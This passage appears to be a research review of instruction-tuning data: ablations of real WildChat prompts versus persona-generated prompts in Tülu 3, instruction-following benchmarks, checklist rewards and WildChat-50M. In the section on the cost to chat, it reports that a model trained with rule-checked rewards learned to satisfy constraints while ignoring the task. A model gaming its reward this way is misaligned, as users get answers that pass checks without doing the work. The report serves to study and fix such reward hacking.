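| DROP | 61.3 | 59.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 59.4 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 62.2 | 62.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 28.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 74.7 |
| **Average** | **60.1** | **58.9** | **58.6** | **58.2** | **58.0** |

Fine-tuning without WildChat lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by about two-fifths. Nine other scores also fell, mostly by three points or less. Only the MATH and safety scores rose. GPT-4 may have complied with some of WildChat's toxic requests and jailbreak attempts, which could explain why the model was safer without this data.

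Removing the persona data had a much narrower effect. IFEval fell by 19.2 points, MATH by 1.4, HumanEval by 1.7 and HumanEval+ by 2.4, while the other eight scores rose. The four scores that fell all measure skills that the persona prompts target, as one would expect if the prompts worked as intended.

However, IFEval accounts for the entire fall in the average when the persona data is removed. The average weights all 12 tests equally, so the 19.2-point loss on IFEval alone lowers it by 1.6 points, slightly more than the actual fall of 1.5. The other 11 tests average 58.9 with the full mix, 59.0 without the persona data, and 57.8 without WildChat.

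The persona data made a very large difference to one skill and hardly any to the rest, while the WildChat data made a substantial difference to chat and possibly a small one to several other skills. Judging by this table, real prompts contributed at least as much to general reasoning and knowledge as the persona prompts did, although nobody chose them for that purpose.

Removing the 29,980 instruction-following prompts almost certainly caused the fall on IFEval, even though they are only about a tenth of the persona data, because the mix contained no other prompts of that kind. Removing the 219,940 mathematics prompts had at most a small effect. The benefit of a targeted prompt evidently depends on how much similar data the mix already contains.

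### Mathematics data that hides the effect

Lambert and colleagues write that removing the persona data lowered the scores on HumanEval, GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, but in their table the GSM8K score rose from 76.2 to 76.8.

A rise of 0.6 is too small to suggest that the 50,000 generated word problems did harm. More likely, they added nothing because the mix already had enough similar problems. The public mathematics data includes 50,000 prompts from OpenMathInstruct 2, which a Llama model generated from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. The label on these prompts in the released mix suggests that they are based on GSM8K's word problems.

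The run without mathematics data helps check this explanation. It appears to remove both the persona problems and the public collections, so the experiments cover three of the four combinations needed to separate their effects.

| Mathematics data in the mix | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 64.1 | 23.5 |
| Public collections only | 76.8 | 30.1 |
| Persona problems only | not reported | not reported |
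| Both | 76.2 | 31.5 |

Adding the public collections raised GSM8K by 12.7 points and MATH by 6.6. Adding the persona problems on top of them changed GSM8K by −0.6 and MATH by +1.4. The public collections alone therefore account for all of the GSM8K gain and about four-fifths of the MATH gain. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the run with only the public collections also lacks the persona prompts for coding and instruction following.)

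The missing combination matters to a developer who has no good public mathematics data, for example in a language other than English. The published runs are consistent with the persona problems alone raising GSM8K to about 76, or only to 66. If the score would have been about 76, the two sources are substitutes, but if it would have been 66, the persona method is a poor way to teach word problems.

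The experiments do support the broader claim that mathematics data improves mathematical performance. Removing that data lowered scores by 12.1 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on MATH, far more than removing any other source changed them. Most of the data is synthetic, so the result is evidence for targeted synthetic prompts, although not specifically for persona-based ones.

The choice of pretrained model affected MATH scores even more than the mathematics data did. When Lambert and colleagues trained other models on the same full mix, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which was pretrained on extra mathematics, scored 56.4, compared with 31.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Switching to another base model of about the same size thus gained 18 to 25 points, while all the mathematics data in the fine-tuning mix gained 8. On GSM8K, the two Qwen models scored 79.2 and 86.3, a smaller gain over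 Llama.

### How much of this is noise

Two training runs on identical data give slightly different models, because a random seed determines things like the order of the examples. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model on the full mix with five seeds, and the average scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. They appear to have run each ablation only once. All four ablations lowered the average by at least 1.2 points, much more than the 0.3-point spread between seeds, so the drops are probably not due to the seed alone.

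The comparison slightly favors the full-mix model. Lambert and colleagues released their best single run at each size, and the full-mix score of 60.1 in the ablation table matches the highest of the five seeds. The five seeds average 59.9. Comparing the best of five runs with a single run exaggerates each fall by about 0.2 points on average, and perhaps by more on tests where the best seed was lucky.

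Individual scores vary more than the average. The five averages have a standard deviation of about 0.13. If the 12 scores varied independently and by similar amounts, a single score would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 × √12, or 0.45, and the difference in that score between two runs would have one of about 0.64. Scores on small tests are likely to vary more than this. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fall of 1.7 points without persona data is about three problems.

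The run without safety data gives a more direct idea of how much scores move for unrelated reasons, because safety prompts have little to do with coding or mathematics. HumanEval fell to 84.5, the same score as in the run without persona data, while MATH rose by 1.1 and IFEval fell by 1.8. Removing the safety data may have had some real side effects, but there is no obvious reason it would make a model worse at writing Python.

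By this standard, the evidence that persona prompts improved coding is very weak. The 1.4-point effect on MATH is also close to what an unrelated change can produce. The IFEval effect is about ten times as large as the one from removing safety data, and noise could not plausibly explain it.

The same check supports WildChat's effect on chat. AlpacaEval 2 fell to 7.5 without WildChat but stayed between 12.0 and 13.5 in the other three ablations. BBH and MMLU also fell noticeably only in the run without WildChat. But DROP and TruthfulQA fell nearly as much without the safety data as without WildChat, and IFEval fell by about two points or more in every ablation, which suggests that the full-mix model's IFEval score was slightly high by chance. Ten scores fell without WildChat, but perhaps only three of those declines are specific to removing it.

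The AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 1.1 points, to 13.5, without the persona data, but this is probably noise. If the score rose because skill data dilutes chat data, as the 2023 mixes seemed to show, it should also have risen without the mathematics data. Removing the persona prompts increases WildChat's share of the mix from 11% to 15%, and removing the mathematics data increases it to about 17%, yet the score fell slightly in the run without mathematics data.

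Changing the chat template, the fixed markers and line breaks that separate the user's messages from the model's, affected the average score about as much as removing all 285,000 persona prompts. When Lambert and colleagues tried five templates on an earlier version of the mix, the average score ranged from 51.6 to 53.0, a difference of 1.4 points.

Lambert and colleagues report the ablations only for the 8B model, so it is uncertain whether a larger model depends on the same data to the same extent. Single-run ablations at 70B would have been nearly useless, because three 70B runs on the full mix with different seeds averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, a range larger than the effect of any ablation on the 8B model.

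### What else left the mix

Neither ablation replaced the data it removed, so the run without WildChat had about 839,000 prompts and the run without persona data had about 654,000. Lambert and colleagues also trained on random samples of the full mix, from 5% to 75%, and found that the average score kept rising as they added data. Some of the drop in scores in each ablation could therefore come from training on less data, regardless of its source.

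The number of prompts removed can't explain the main differences, though. The persona ablation removed almost three times as many prompts as the WildChat ablation, yet BBH, DROP and MMLU rose slightly without the persona data and fell without WildChat. Quantity might explain some smaller changes, such as the 2.1-point rise in TruthfulQA without the persona data, since TruthfulQA scores fell as the samples grew larger. But TruthfulQA fell by 1.6 points without WildChat, so the type of data seems to matter there too.

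A more serious problem is that the WildChat run compares real chat prompts with almost no chat prompts. A fair test of whether it matters that the prompts are real would replace the 100,000 WildChat conversations with 100,000 synthetic ones on similar topics, answered by the same model. Lambert and colleagues did not run this test. Their result shows that a mix dominated by mathematics, code and existing language tasks needs some general conversation, but not that the conversation has to come from real users.

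The responses in the two sources also came from different models, and Feuer and Hegde found that the choice of response model alone can change chat scores. Removing WildChat takes away the mix's main source of conversational answers in the style of GPT-4. Losing that style may have lowered the scores given by AlpacaEval 2's usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, as much as losing the variety of the prompts.

The persona prompts, however, had the advantage of targeting tests in the evaluation suite. Their templates were designed to produce problems like those in MATH and GSM8K, while WildChat users were not trying to write training data for BBH. Such targeting is reasonable for a developer who cares about those skills, but it makes the two sources hard to compare. The ablation table also reports only tests that Lambert and colleagues used while developing the mix. They held out other tests to check whether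 skills generalize, which matters especially for the large gain on IFEval.

These problems weaken the chat finding more than the instruction-following one. Precise instruction following clearly depended on the persona data, since response model, quantity and noise can't plausibly account for a 19-point difference on a test scored by a program. The mix also clearly needed WildChat for chat performance, but it is unclear whether it needed the real prompts, the GPT-4 responses or simply more conversation.

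### Preference tuning with the same sources

The next stage of Tülu 3 trains on pairs of responses. For each prompt, four models from a pool of 22 each write a response, and GPT-4o rates every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating becomes the chosen response, and a random one with a lower rating becomes the rejected response. For some prompts, one of the responses comes from the fine-tuned Tülu 3 model.

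Lambert and colleagues use a version of DPO that corrects for length. With the same symbols as before, and with |y| for the number of tokens in a response, training maximises

log σ( (β/|y₁|) log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − (β/|y₂|) log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

The log ratio for a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so it can become large simply because the response is long. Dividing by length gives an average per token, which reduces the incentive to write longer answers. In the Tülu 3 tests, DPO with this change worked better than ordinary DPO and two other methods.

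The Tülu 3 team chose the preference data by starting with prompts from the fine-tuning mix and adding other sources one at a time. The final mixes differed between the two model sizes.

| Prompts for preference pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of the fine-tuning mix | 116,355 | 116,355 |
| WildChat prompts already used in fine-tuning | 17,207 | 17,207 |
| New WildChat prompts | – | 82,783 |
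| UltraFeedback, an older public preference dataset | 41,635 | 41,635 |
| Prompts with explicit constraints | 96,212 | 76,322 |
| **Total** | **271,409** | **334,302** |

There are no separate rows for persona mathematics or persona coding prompts because Lambert and colleagues left them out after testing them. Pairs built on these prompts did not improve the mathematics or coding scores and slightly lowered the average. Adding WildChat pairs generally helped. Only the persona prompts for instruction following improved their target skill at this stage, and only the 8B mix kept them.

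The failure may be because the pairs don't reliably teach correctness. If two solutions to an algebra problem both reach the right answer, GPT-4o may rate the one with the clearer explanation higher, which teaches the model to explain clearly. If both are wrong, the pair may reward a mistake. GPT-4o can also misjudge a solution, since it rates responses without a program to check the answer.

But preference tuning without the extra persona pairs did improve mathematics, raising the 8B model's GSM8K score from 76.2 to 84.3 and its MATH score from 31.5 to 42.0. More than a third of the fine-tuning mix consists of mathematics prompts, so the sample of it that Lambert and colleagues started from probably included many. Persona problems did little for GSM8K in fine-tuning because the mix already had plenty of mathematics, and the persona pairs may have failed for the same reason.

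This stage had a much larger effect on chat, raising the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 21.1 points, more than four times the 4.9 points it lost when WildChat was left out of fine-tuning. Real prompts were a small part of the data that produced this gain. About 28,000 of the 8B model's pairs, or 10%, came directly from WildChat (including nearly 11,000 among the prompts with constraints), and the sample of the fine-tuning mix contributed some more. The other prompts ranged from mathematics problems to existing language tasks.

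A likely explanation is that the model learned from GPT-4o's ratings what a judge prefers in an answer, and that this carried over from all kinds of prompts to AlpacaEval 2. If so, chat scores at this stage depend less on the source of the prompts than on the source of the judgments. Settling this would require a run with no real prompts, but every addition was made to a base that already contained some WildChat prompts.

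The differences between preference mixes were also small. Average scores for the 14 combinations that Lambert and colleagues list ranged from 60.5 to 62.3. Many combinations next to each other in the ranking differed by less than 0.3, the range between random seeds in fine-tuning. The ranking is a reasonable way to choose a mix when training each candidate many times is too expensive, but it is weak evidence about the effect of any one source.

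The number of different prompts had a clearer effect. Scores rose as Lambert and colleagues added pairs with new prompts. But when they expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by making more pairs from the four responses to each of its 64,000 prompts, the average score did not improve, and scores on AlpacaEval, GSM8K and DROP fell slightly. A developer who wants a larger preference dataset therefore needs more prompts, from users or from a model. In a post on the release, Lambert and colleagues predicted that preference datasets would eventually have about as many prompts as fine-tuning datasets.

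In a direct comparison, prompts that the model had not seen in fine-tuning worked slightly better than reused ones, and combining the two worked best. This favours sources that can keep supplying new prompts. But the 82,783 new WildChat prompts were part of the best mix only for the 70B model, not for the 8B model. Either the larger model benefits more from extra real prompts, or the differences between mixes were too small to rank them reliably.

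It is also uncertain whether the fine-tuning results would hold after preference tuning, because the ablated models were trained only through SFT. A model without persona data would start preference tuning with an IFEval score of 53.6, but it would then train on tens of thousands of pairs with explicit constraints, which might recover much of the loss. A 4.9-point disadvantage on AlpacaEval 2 might also shrink or disappear during a stage that adds 21 points. Nobody has reported how removing either source affects the finished model, which is the one developers care about.

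Tülu 3's final stage is reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers. It uses human-written problems with known answers from the GSM8K and MATH training sets for mathematics, and prompts with checkable constraints for instruction following. This stage raised the 8B model's GSM8K score by another 3.3 points, MATH by 1.7 and IFEval by 1.3. It does not depend on WildChat or the persona mathematics problems. The persona problems would be harder to use here because the only available answer to each is GPT-4o's solution, and a checker that relied on it would sometimes reward the model for repeating GPT-4o's mistakes.

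## Generated constraints and precise instruction following

When Lambert and colleagues removed the persona data, the model's IFEval score fell by 19 points, the biggest change in any of the Tülu 3 ablations. They had written their prompts around the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, and the model's scores on unfamiliar constraints suggest that it mostly learned those types rather than how to follow constraints in general. Later work got more transfer by training on a wider variety of constraints.

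### From a constraint to a training prompt

IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, according to *When Thinking Fails* (2025). Each entry contains the prompt, identifiers for its constraints and the values they require, such as a word count. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a version of the test for 14 Indian languages, keeps the same format. A program uses the identifiers to select the checks and runs them with the values.

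Lambert and colleagues made the 29,980 persona prompts for this skill by first writing 33 example instructions, one or two for each of the 25 types. They then gave GPT-4o one example and one persona at a time and asked it to write a new instruction. GPT-4o also wrote the responses.

Suppose the example is "Answer in exactly three bullet points" and the persona is a ferry captain. GPT-4o might write, "List what a new deckhand should check before the first crossing of the day. Use exactly five bullet points." A program then checks that exactly five lines of the response start with a bullet mark. If the prompt also banned the word "safety", the program would search for that word too. Lambert and colleagues count an IFEval prompt as correct only if the response passes every check.

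The program checks nothing else, so five off-topic bullet points would pass and an excellent list of six would fail. This matters little in SFT, because GPT-4o's responses presumably answer the question. It matters much more in RL, where the check supplies the reward.

Each persona leads to a different topic, so these prompts share little wording with IFEval's. Lambert and colleagues searched for contaminated training data by looking for runs of eight matching tokens. That method can't detect when two prompts on different topics set the same kind of constraint. The persona prompts could therefore pass the contamination check while covering every type of constraint in IFEval.

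### Three sets of preference pairs

For preference tuning, Lambert and colleagues made three sets of prompts with constraints, one of them from real requests.

| Set | Prompts | Where the constraint comes from | Effect on IFEval | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona IF | 19,890 | GPT-4o writes it as part of a persona prompt | Clear rise | Small, up in one mix and down in another |
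| IF-augmented | 65,530 | Added to an existing instruction | Up 1 point, in a checked version | Slightly down, in a checked version |
| WildChat-IF | 10,792 | A WildChat user wrote it | Not reported | Up 0.7 |

The persona pairs worked best on IFEval, but the three sets differ in more than their prompts. For each persona pair, GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to loosen one constraint, and the response to the looser prompt became the rejected one. For example, if the ferry captain's prompt no longer asked for five bullet points, the new response might have eight. The chosen response has five, so the pair teaches the model to write the number of bullet points requested.

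The other two sets rely on GPT-4o's usual ratings of general quality, so nothing guarantees that the chosen response obeys the constraint or that the rejected one breaks it. When Lambert and colleagues ran the checks on the chosen responses in about 66,000 new IF-augmented pairs, only about 26,000 passed. Training on those 26,000 pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point, perhaps because many of the rejected responses had also obeyed the constraint.

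Lambert and colleagues found the real prompts for WildChat-IF by asking GPT-4 whether each WildChat request contained a constraint. Adding these pairs to a mix that already had IF-augmented pairs raised the average score from 60.87 to 61.59, though this result comes from a single run. Both final mixes include WildChat-IF. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses it for RL on tasks that no program can check.

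A fair comparison of real and generated constraints would build the pairs the same way for both. In the current comparison, the persona set's advantage may come entirely from rejected responses that break a known constraint, and a developer could make such pairs from real prompts too.

### Constraints the model had not practised

Lambert and colleagues wrote a second test, IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data), with 52 constraints that are not in IFEval. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires a keyword in a particular sentence. They added most of these constraints to WildChat prompts that they had kept out of training, and did not look at the scores while developing the model.

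The final 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD. The 70B model scored 83.2 and 27.8. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct also scored lower on IFEval-OOD, with 34.5 compared to 88.0 on IFEval, so Lambert and colleagues conclude that models in general overfit to IFEval.

The low scores alone are weak evidence of overfitting, because many of the new constraints are harder. One requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, which most careful human writers would fail to do. The ablations are better evidence, since they compare models on the same test. Adding the persona data raised scores on IFEval by 19 points. On IFEval-OOD, which tests unfamiliar constraints, the fine-tuned 8B model scored 17.6 with the data and 18.0 without it.

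This result doesn't seem to be due to the test being too hard to register progress, since preference tuning raised the 8B model's score from 17.6 to 23.9. Real prompts didn't help either. The run without WildChat scored 20.8, the highest of all the ablations, even though most of the test is built on WildChat prompts. With a few hundred test prompts, a difference of three points could easily be noise.

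*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) developed this idea into a public benchmark, IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 constraints, many of which are also in IFEval-OOD. People outside the team suggested some of the constraints from their own use of language models, and the researchers wrote the rest to cover skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a short Python program could check, and annotators confirmed that each one made sense with its prompt.

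By mid-2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80 on IFEval. On IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50. These models are now old, and their developers haven't published enough about the training data to show whether the models were trained on IFEval's constraints. The low IFBench scores could reflect harder constraints, overfitting to IFEval, or both.

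### Training on more varied constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues then tested whether training on more varied constraints would transfer. They wrote 29 new training constraints, which they call IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. To make each prompt, they took an instruction from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix, which contains both real and generated prompts, and attached up to six constraints. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 of these prompts.

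They trained with GRPO, an RL method in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt (16 here) and learns to favour those that score above the rest. Each response earns a reward for every constraint it meets.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference tuning | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
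| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |

These models improved by 15 to 28 points on IFBench, far too much to be noise, since a score near 45 on 300 prompts has a standard error of about three points. The models that started from pretraining alone did best. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to reasoning, because they told these models to think before answering but used ordinary chat formats for the others. The difference could also come from the starting point.

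Some of this transfer was between very similar constraints. IFTrain and IFBench both include, in the same words, a constraint that a keyword appear as a given word of a given sentence. IFTrain also has a constraint requiring one palindrome, while IFBench has one requiring ten. In IFTrain, the model must copy a span of text marked by character positions, and in IFBench, one marked by word positions. However, the Tülu model's score on IFBench's word constraints rose from 7.0 to 48.1, and that group also includes rules with no close equivalent in IFTrain, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. Pyatkin and colleagues don't report scores for individual constraints, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the near copies.

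IFEval performance was best when IFTrain included all 25 of IFEval's own constraints, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many it included. Training on IFEval's constraint types mainly improves IFEval scores, which is consistent with the Tülu 3 ablation.

The range of numbers in the training constraints also affected how well models followed constraints at test time. In one experiment, a model trained on, for example, limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than a model trained on the test range. It had evidently learned something narrower than obeying whatever limit it was given. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, or better, so developers can easily fix this by widening the range.

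Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also gave better scores than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts have at most two.

Some evidence suggests that models learn more than the specific constraints they train on. When Pyatkin and colleagues left out all the constraints on letter case, or all those on detectable format, IFEval scores barely changed. (The Tülu model already passed 94% of the format constraints before this training, so it had little room to improve on them.) In *VerIF* (2025), RL on five broad types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style) improved performance on most of IFEval's types, including some outside the five. IFEval's constraints are more like one another than like IFBench's, so this too may be transfer between similar constraints.

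The training method mattered more on IFEval, the familiar test, than on IFBench, the unfamiliar one. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu model on the same 31,751 prompts with both DPO and GRPO. On IFEval, GRPO scored 89.7 and DPO 79.7. On IFBench, they scored 30.6 and 29.3, a difference well within the noise. Both IFBench scores are far below the main run's 44.6, and the experiments don't isolate what caused the 14-point gap between GRPO and that run.

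### The cost to chat

The Tülu model that gained 19 points on IFBench lost 12 on AlpacaEval 2, falling from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on GSM8K, MMLU and BBH changed by about two points or less. The AlpacaEval 2 drop erased more than half of the model's earlier gain from preference tuning, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the damage as slight.

This happens because the reward comes from a program that checks only the constraints, so a response can ignore the task without being penalized. In one example, the prompt is a word problem about the best price for potted flowers. The prompt also requires certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem.

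To measure the problem more broadly, Pyatkin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate responses against the prompts with the constraints removed. Ratings on both IFEval and IFBench were lower after RL. Some loss is unavoidable, because never repeating a word makes a tiramisu recipe worse. But a solution to the flower problem would have fitted easily into 972 words.

Their remedy adds a reward model that judges whether the response answers the request. With V for the reward from the checks and S for the reward model's score, the final reward F is

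F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score, so a response that meets the constraints now earns a bonus if it also scores above average and a penalty if it doesn't.

This brought AlpacaEval 2 back to 31.6, but IFBench fell to 30, only 4.5 points above its starting score. IFEval was 86.1. The combination gave up about three-quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints, so Pyatkin and colleagues are generous in calling it a good balance. The run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 for a typical run, so longer training might recover some of the loss.

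### The constraints that real users write

People's requests also include constraints that simple rules can't check. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) introduced RealInstruct, a set of real user instructions, each split into a task and its constraints. The 302 test instructions have an average of 3.5 constraints each, and the constraints cover more than 20 types. The researchers found rule-based checking infeasible for such open-ended requests, so they used a judge model instead.

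One WildBench user, quoted in *EvalAgent* (2025), wanted a training program for building muscle at home, six days a week, with no equipment, no pull-up bar and no cardio. Code could count the training days, but checking that every exercise is possible without equipment requires knowledge of the exercises. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints from real users have no easily checked answer, and that the constraints they wrote themselves can seem contrived.

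*ComplexIF* (2026) argues that real requests often combine format constraints with instructions about meaning, while most benchmarks test only one of the two. Its own benchmark has a separate part for each. Instructions for AI agents are even more demanding. In AgentIF, a test that *SEIF* (2026) uses, the instructions come from 50 real applications and average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, including conditions and rules for using tools.

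Training on real constraints requires a way to score responses against them. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes one that uses 130,000 WildChat instructions. For each instruction, several small models write responses of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then identifies ways these responses could fail and writes a list of yes-or-no questions, each weighted by importance. For "make a sentence with 'dense'", the questions cover whether the text contains the word and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence.

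The model in training, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, then writes two responses to each instruction. The larger model scores each response from 0 to 100 on every question 25 times, and the pipeline averages the scores. If a program can check an item exactly, the pipeline includes the program's result in the average. The response with the higher weighted total becomes the chosen response. Training uses only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. The researchers call the method reinforcement learning, but the training step is DPO.

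The experiment compared checklists with other ways of scoring responses to the same pool of WildChat prompts. InFoBench and FollowBench use judge models to score responses to requests with several constraints, many of them about content. The FollowBench column gives the share of responses that met every constraint.

| How the pairs were scored | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
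| No further training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge model, one overall score | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 |

All the trained models in this table learned from real prompts, but they improved at different things. The Skywork reward model was best for chat, and the checklists were best for constraints. The scoring determined whether the model learned to follow the constraints in the prompts. This fits the Tülu 3 results, where pairs built to differ on a constraint worked much better than pairs that GPT-4o had rated for general quality.

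The checklist model's gain on IFEval is small, and it nearly disappears under strict scoring (72.5 before, 72.6 after), which checks the whole response, including extras such as an opening line before the answer. The six-point gain on InFoBench is more convincing, although that benchmark, like the checklists, splits each request into separate requirements for a judge to score. On FollowBench, the largest improvement was on content constraints, from 60.0 to 66.4. These specify what an answer must cover, as when a user asks about interest rates and also asks for the effect of inflation.

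*VerIF* reports a similar difference between programs and judges in an ablation. When both supplied rewards, the model scored 84.5 on IFEval and 72.0 on CFBench, which tests constraints drawn from real-life scenarios. It scored 76.2 and 73.0 without the programs, and 74.7 and 59.0 without the judge. The programs therefore helped only on IFEval's checkable constraints, while the judge helped on both benchmarks.

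Pyatkin and colleagues also used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as one of their starting models, so the results can be roughly compared. Generated constraints with programmatic rewards raised its IFEval score to 89.1, and WildChat prompts with checklists raised it to 77.3. The generated prompts were clearly better for constraints that a program can check, though some of their advantage comes from using RL instead of DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues didn't report InFoBench or FollowBench scores, and the checklist researchers didn't report IFBench scores. It is therefore unknown whether training on artificial constraints helps with requests like the home training program, or whether training on real requests helps with constraints like palindromes.

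## The same real prompts answered by different models: WildChat-50M

When Lambert and colleagues left WildChat out of their fine-tuning mix, they removed both the real prompts and GPT-4's answers, so the loss of either could explain the drop in chat scores. In January 2025, Feuer and Hegde separated the two effects by keeping the WildChat prompts and changing the model that answered them.

The WildChat-50M dataset adds answers from more than 50 openly available models to about a million WildChat conversations. The models range from 0.5 to 104 billion parameters. Generating the answers took about two months and 10,000 hours of GPU time.

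The users' messages stay the same whichever model answers, even in long conversations. A user's second message responded to ChatGPT's first answer, so it may not fit another model's answer. For example, a user might ask to "make the third point shorter" when the new answer has no third point. This problem affects all the open models, so it probably doesn't distort comparisons between them much.

### Six response models compared

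In the main experiment, Feuer and Hegde fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B six times, each time on 250,000 WildChat conversations answered by a different model. The response models came from Alibaba (Qwen), Meta (Llama), AI21 (Jamba) and Cohere (Command R+). GPT-4o-mini judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MuSR tests reasoning about long stories, and MixEval uses questions from many older benchmarks. All scores are percentages except those for MT-Bench.

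| Test | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2 7B | Jamba 1.5 Mini | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 41.0 | 24.9 | 21.1 | 17.3 | 25.1 | 13.4 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.86 | 6.23 | 6.26 | 6.03 | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| MixEval | 65 | 65 | 65 | 61 | 57 | 60 |
| IFEval | 37 | 34 | 38 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| BBH | 48 | 47 | 46 | 49 | 47 | 49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30 | 31 | 33 | 30 | 29 | 32 |
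| GPQA | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 31 |
| MuSR | 40 | 39 | 37 | 42 | 38 | 39 |
| MATH | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With the prompts fixed, the best AlpacaEval 2 score was three times the worst, while BBH scores differed by only three points. The differences on GPQA and MuSR are small enough to be noise. The 12-point spread on IFEval is too large to be noise, so the choice of response model also affected how well the trained model followed constraints, even though the prompts weren't selected for that skill.

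Larger response models did not reliably produce better training data. Training on answers from Command R+, the largest of the six at 104 billion parameters, gave the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score. Training on answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the best scores on IFEval and MMLU-Pro.

The mathematics scores suggest that ordinary chat prompts teach very little mathematics, whichever model answers them, but the test's scoring was seriously flawed. The test is the version of MATH used by the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and has 1,324 problems of the highest difficulty. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that the scorer rejected correct answers unless they ended with a set phrase. Replacing the scorer in February 2025 raised scores by an average of 4.66 points across 3,751 models and more than doubled those of Qwen models.

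Feuer and Hegde's results came out a month earlier, so they presumably used the old scorer. The average correction is about as large as their scores. In a thread on the leaderboard's forum, *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user had asked why that model did so badly on MATH, and the staff blamed its answer format. A Llama model that copied Qwen's way of finishing a solution could lose marks for the same reason. The response models may therefore differ more in how much their responses improve mathematical ability than the table suggests.

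### Trained models beside their response models

Comparing a trained model with the model that supplied its answers gives better evidence on mathematics. Feuer and Hegde tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct alongside the Llama they had trained on its WildChat answers. Both started from the same pretrained model, and Meta did the post-training for the Instruct version. Feuer and Hegde did the same test with Qwen2 7B.

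| Pretrained model | Post-training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildChat, answered by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.1 | 38 | 33 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's own | 30.8 | 42 | 38 | 12 |
| Qwen2 7B | WildChat, answered by Qwen2 7B Instruct | 27.1 | 40 | 42 | 19 |
| Qwen2 7B | Alibaba's own | 33.1 | 42 | 40 | 19 |

The two Llama models share the same pretraining, so the difference between their MATH scores, 4 and 12, must come from post-training. Meta's post-training brought out mathematical ability that training on 250,000 WildChat conversations did not, even when Meta's post-trained model wrote the answers.

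Qwen2 7B showed no such gap, scoring between 17 and 21 on MATH with all three response models tried on it. It had probably learned more mathematics in pretraining, and training on chat data evidently didn't stop it from using that mathematics. The choice of pretrained model therefore mattered far more for mathematics than the choice of response model.

More chat data didn't help with mathematics either. When Feuer and Hegde doubled the training set to 500,000 conversations for four of the response models, all four trained Llamas scored 4 or 5 on MATH. Their IFEval scores all rose by 2 to 4 points. Any one of these gains could be noise, but four together suggest that more chat data helps a little with following instructions.

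### How style passes to the trained model

Each Llama model was trained on 500,000 conversations. Feuer and Hegde counted formatting elements in answers to 80 MT-Bench turns to see what the trained models had copied.

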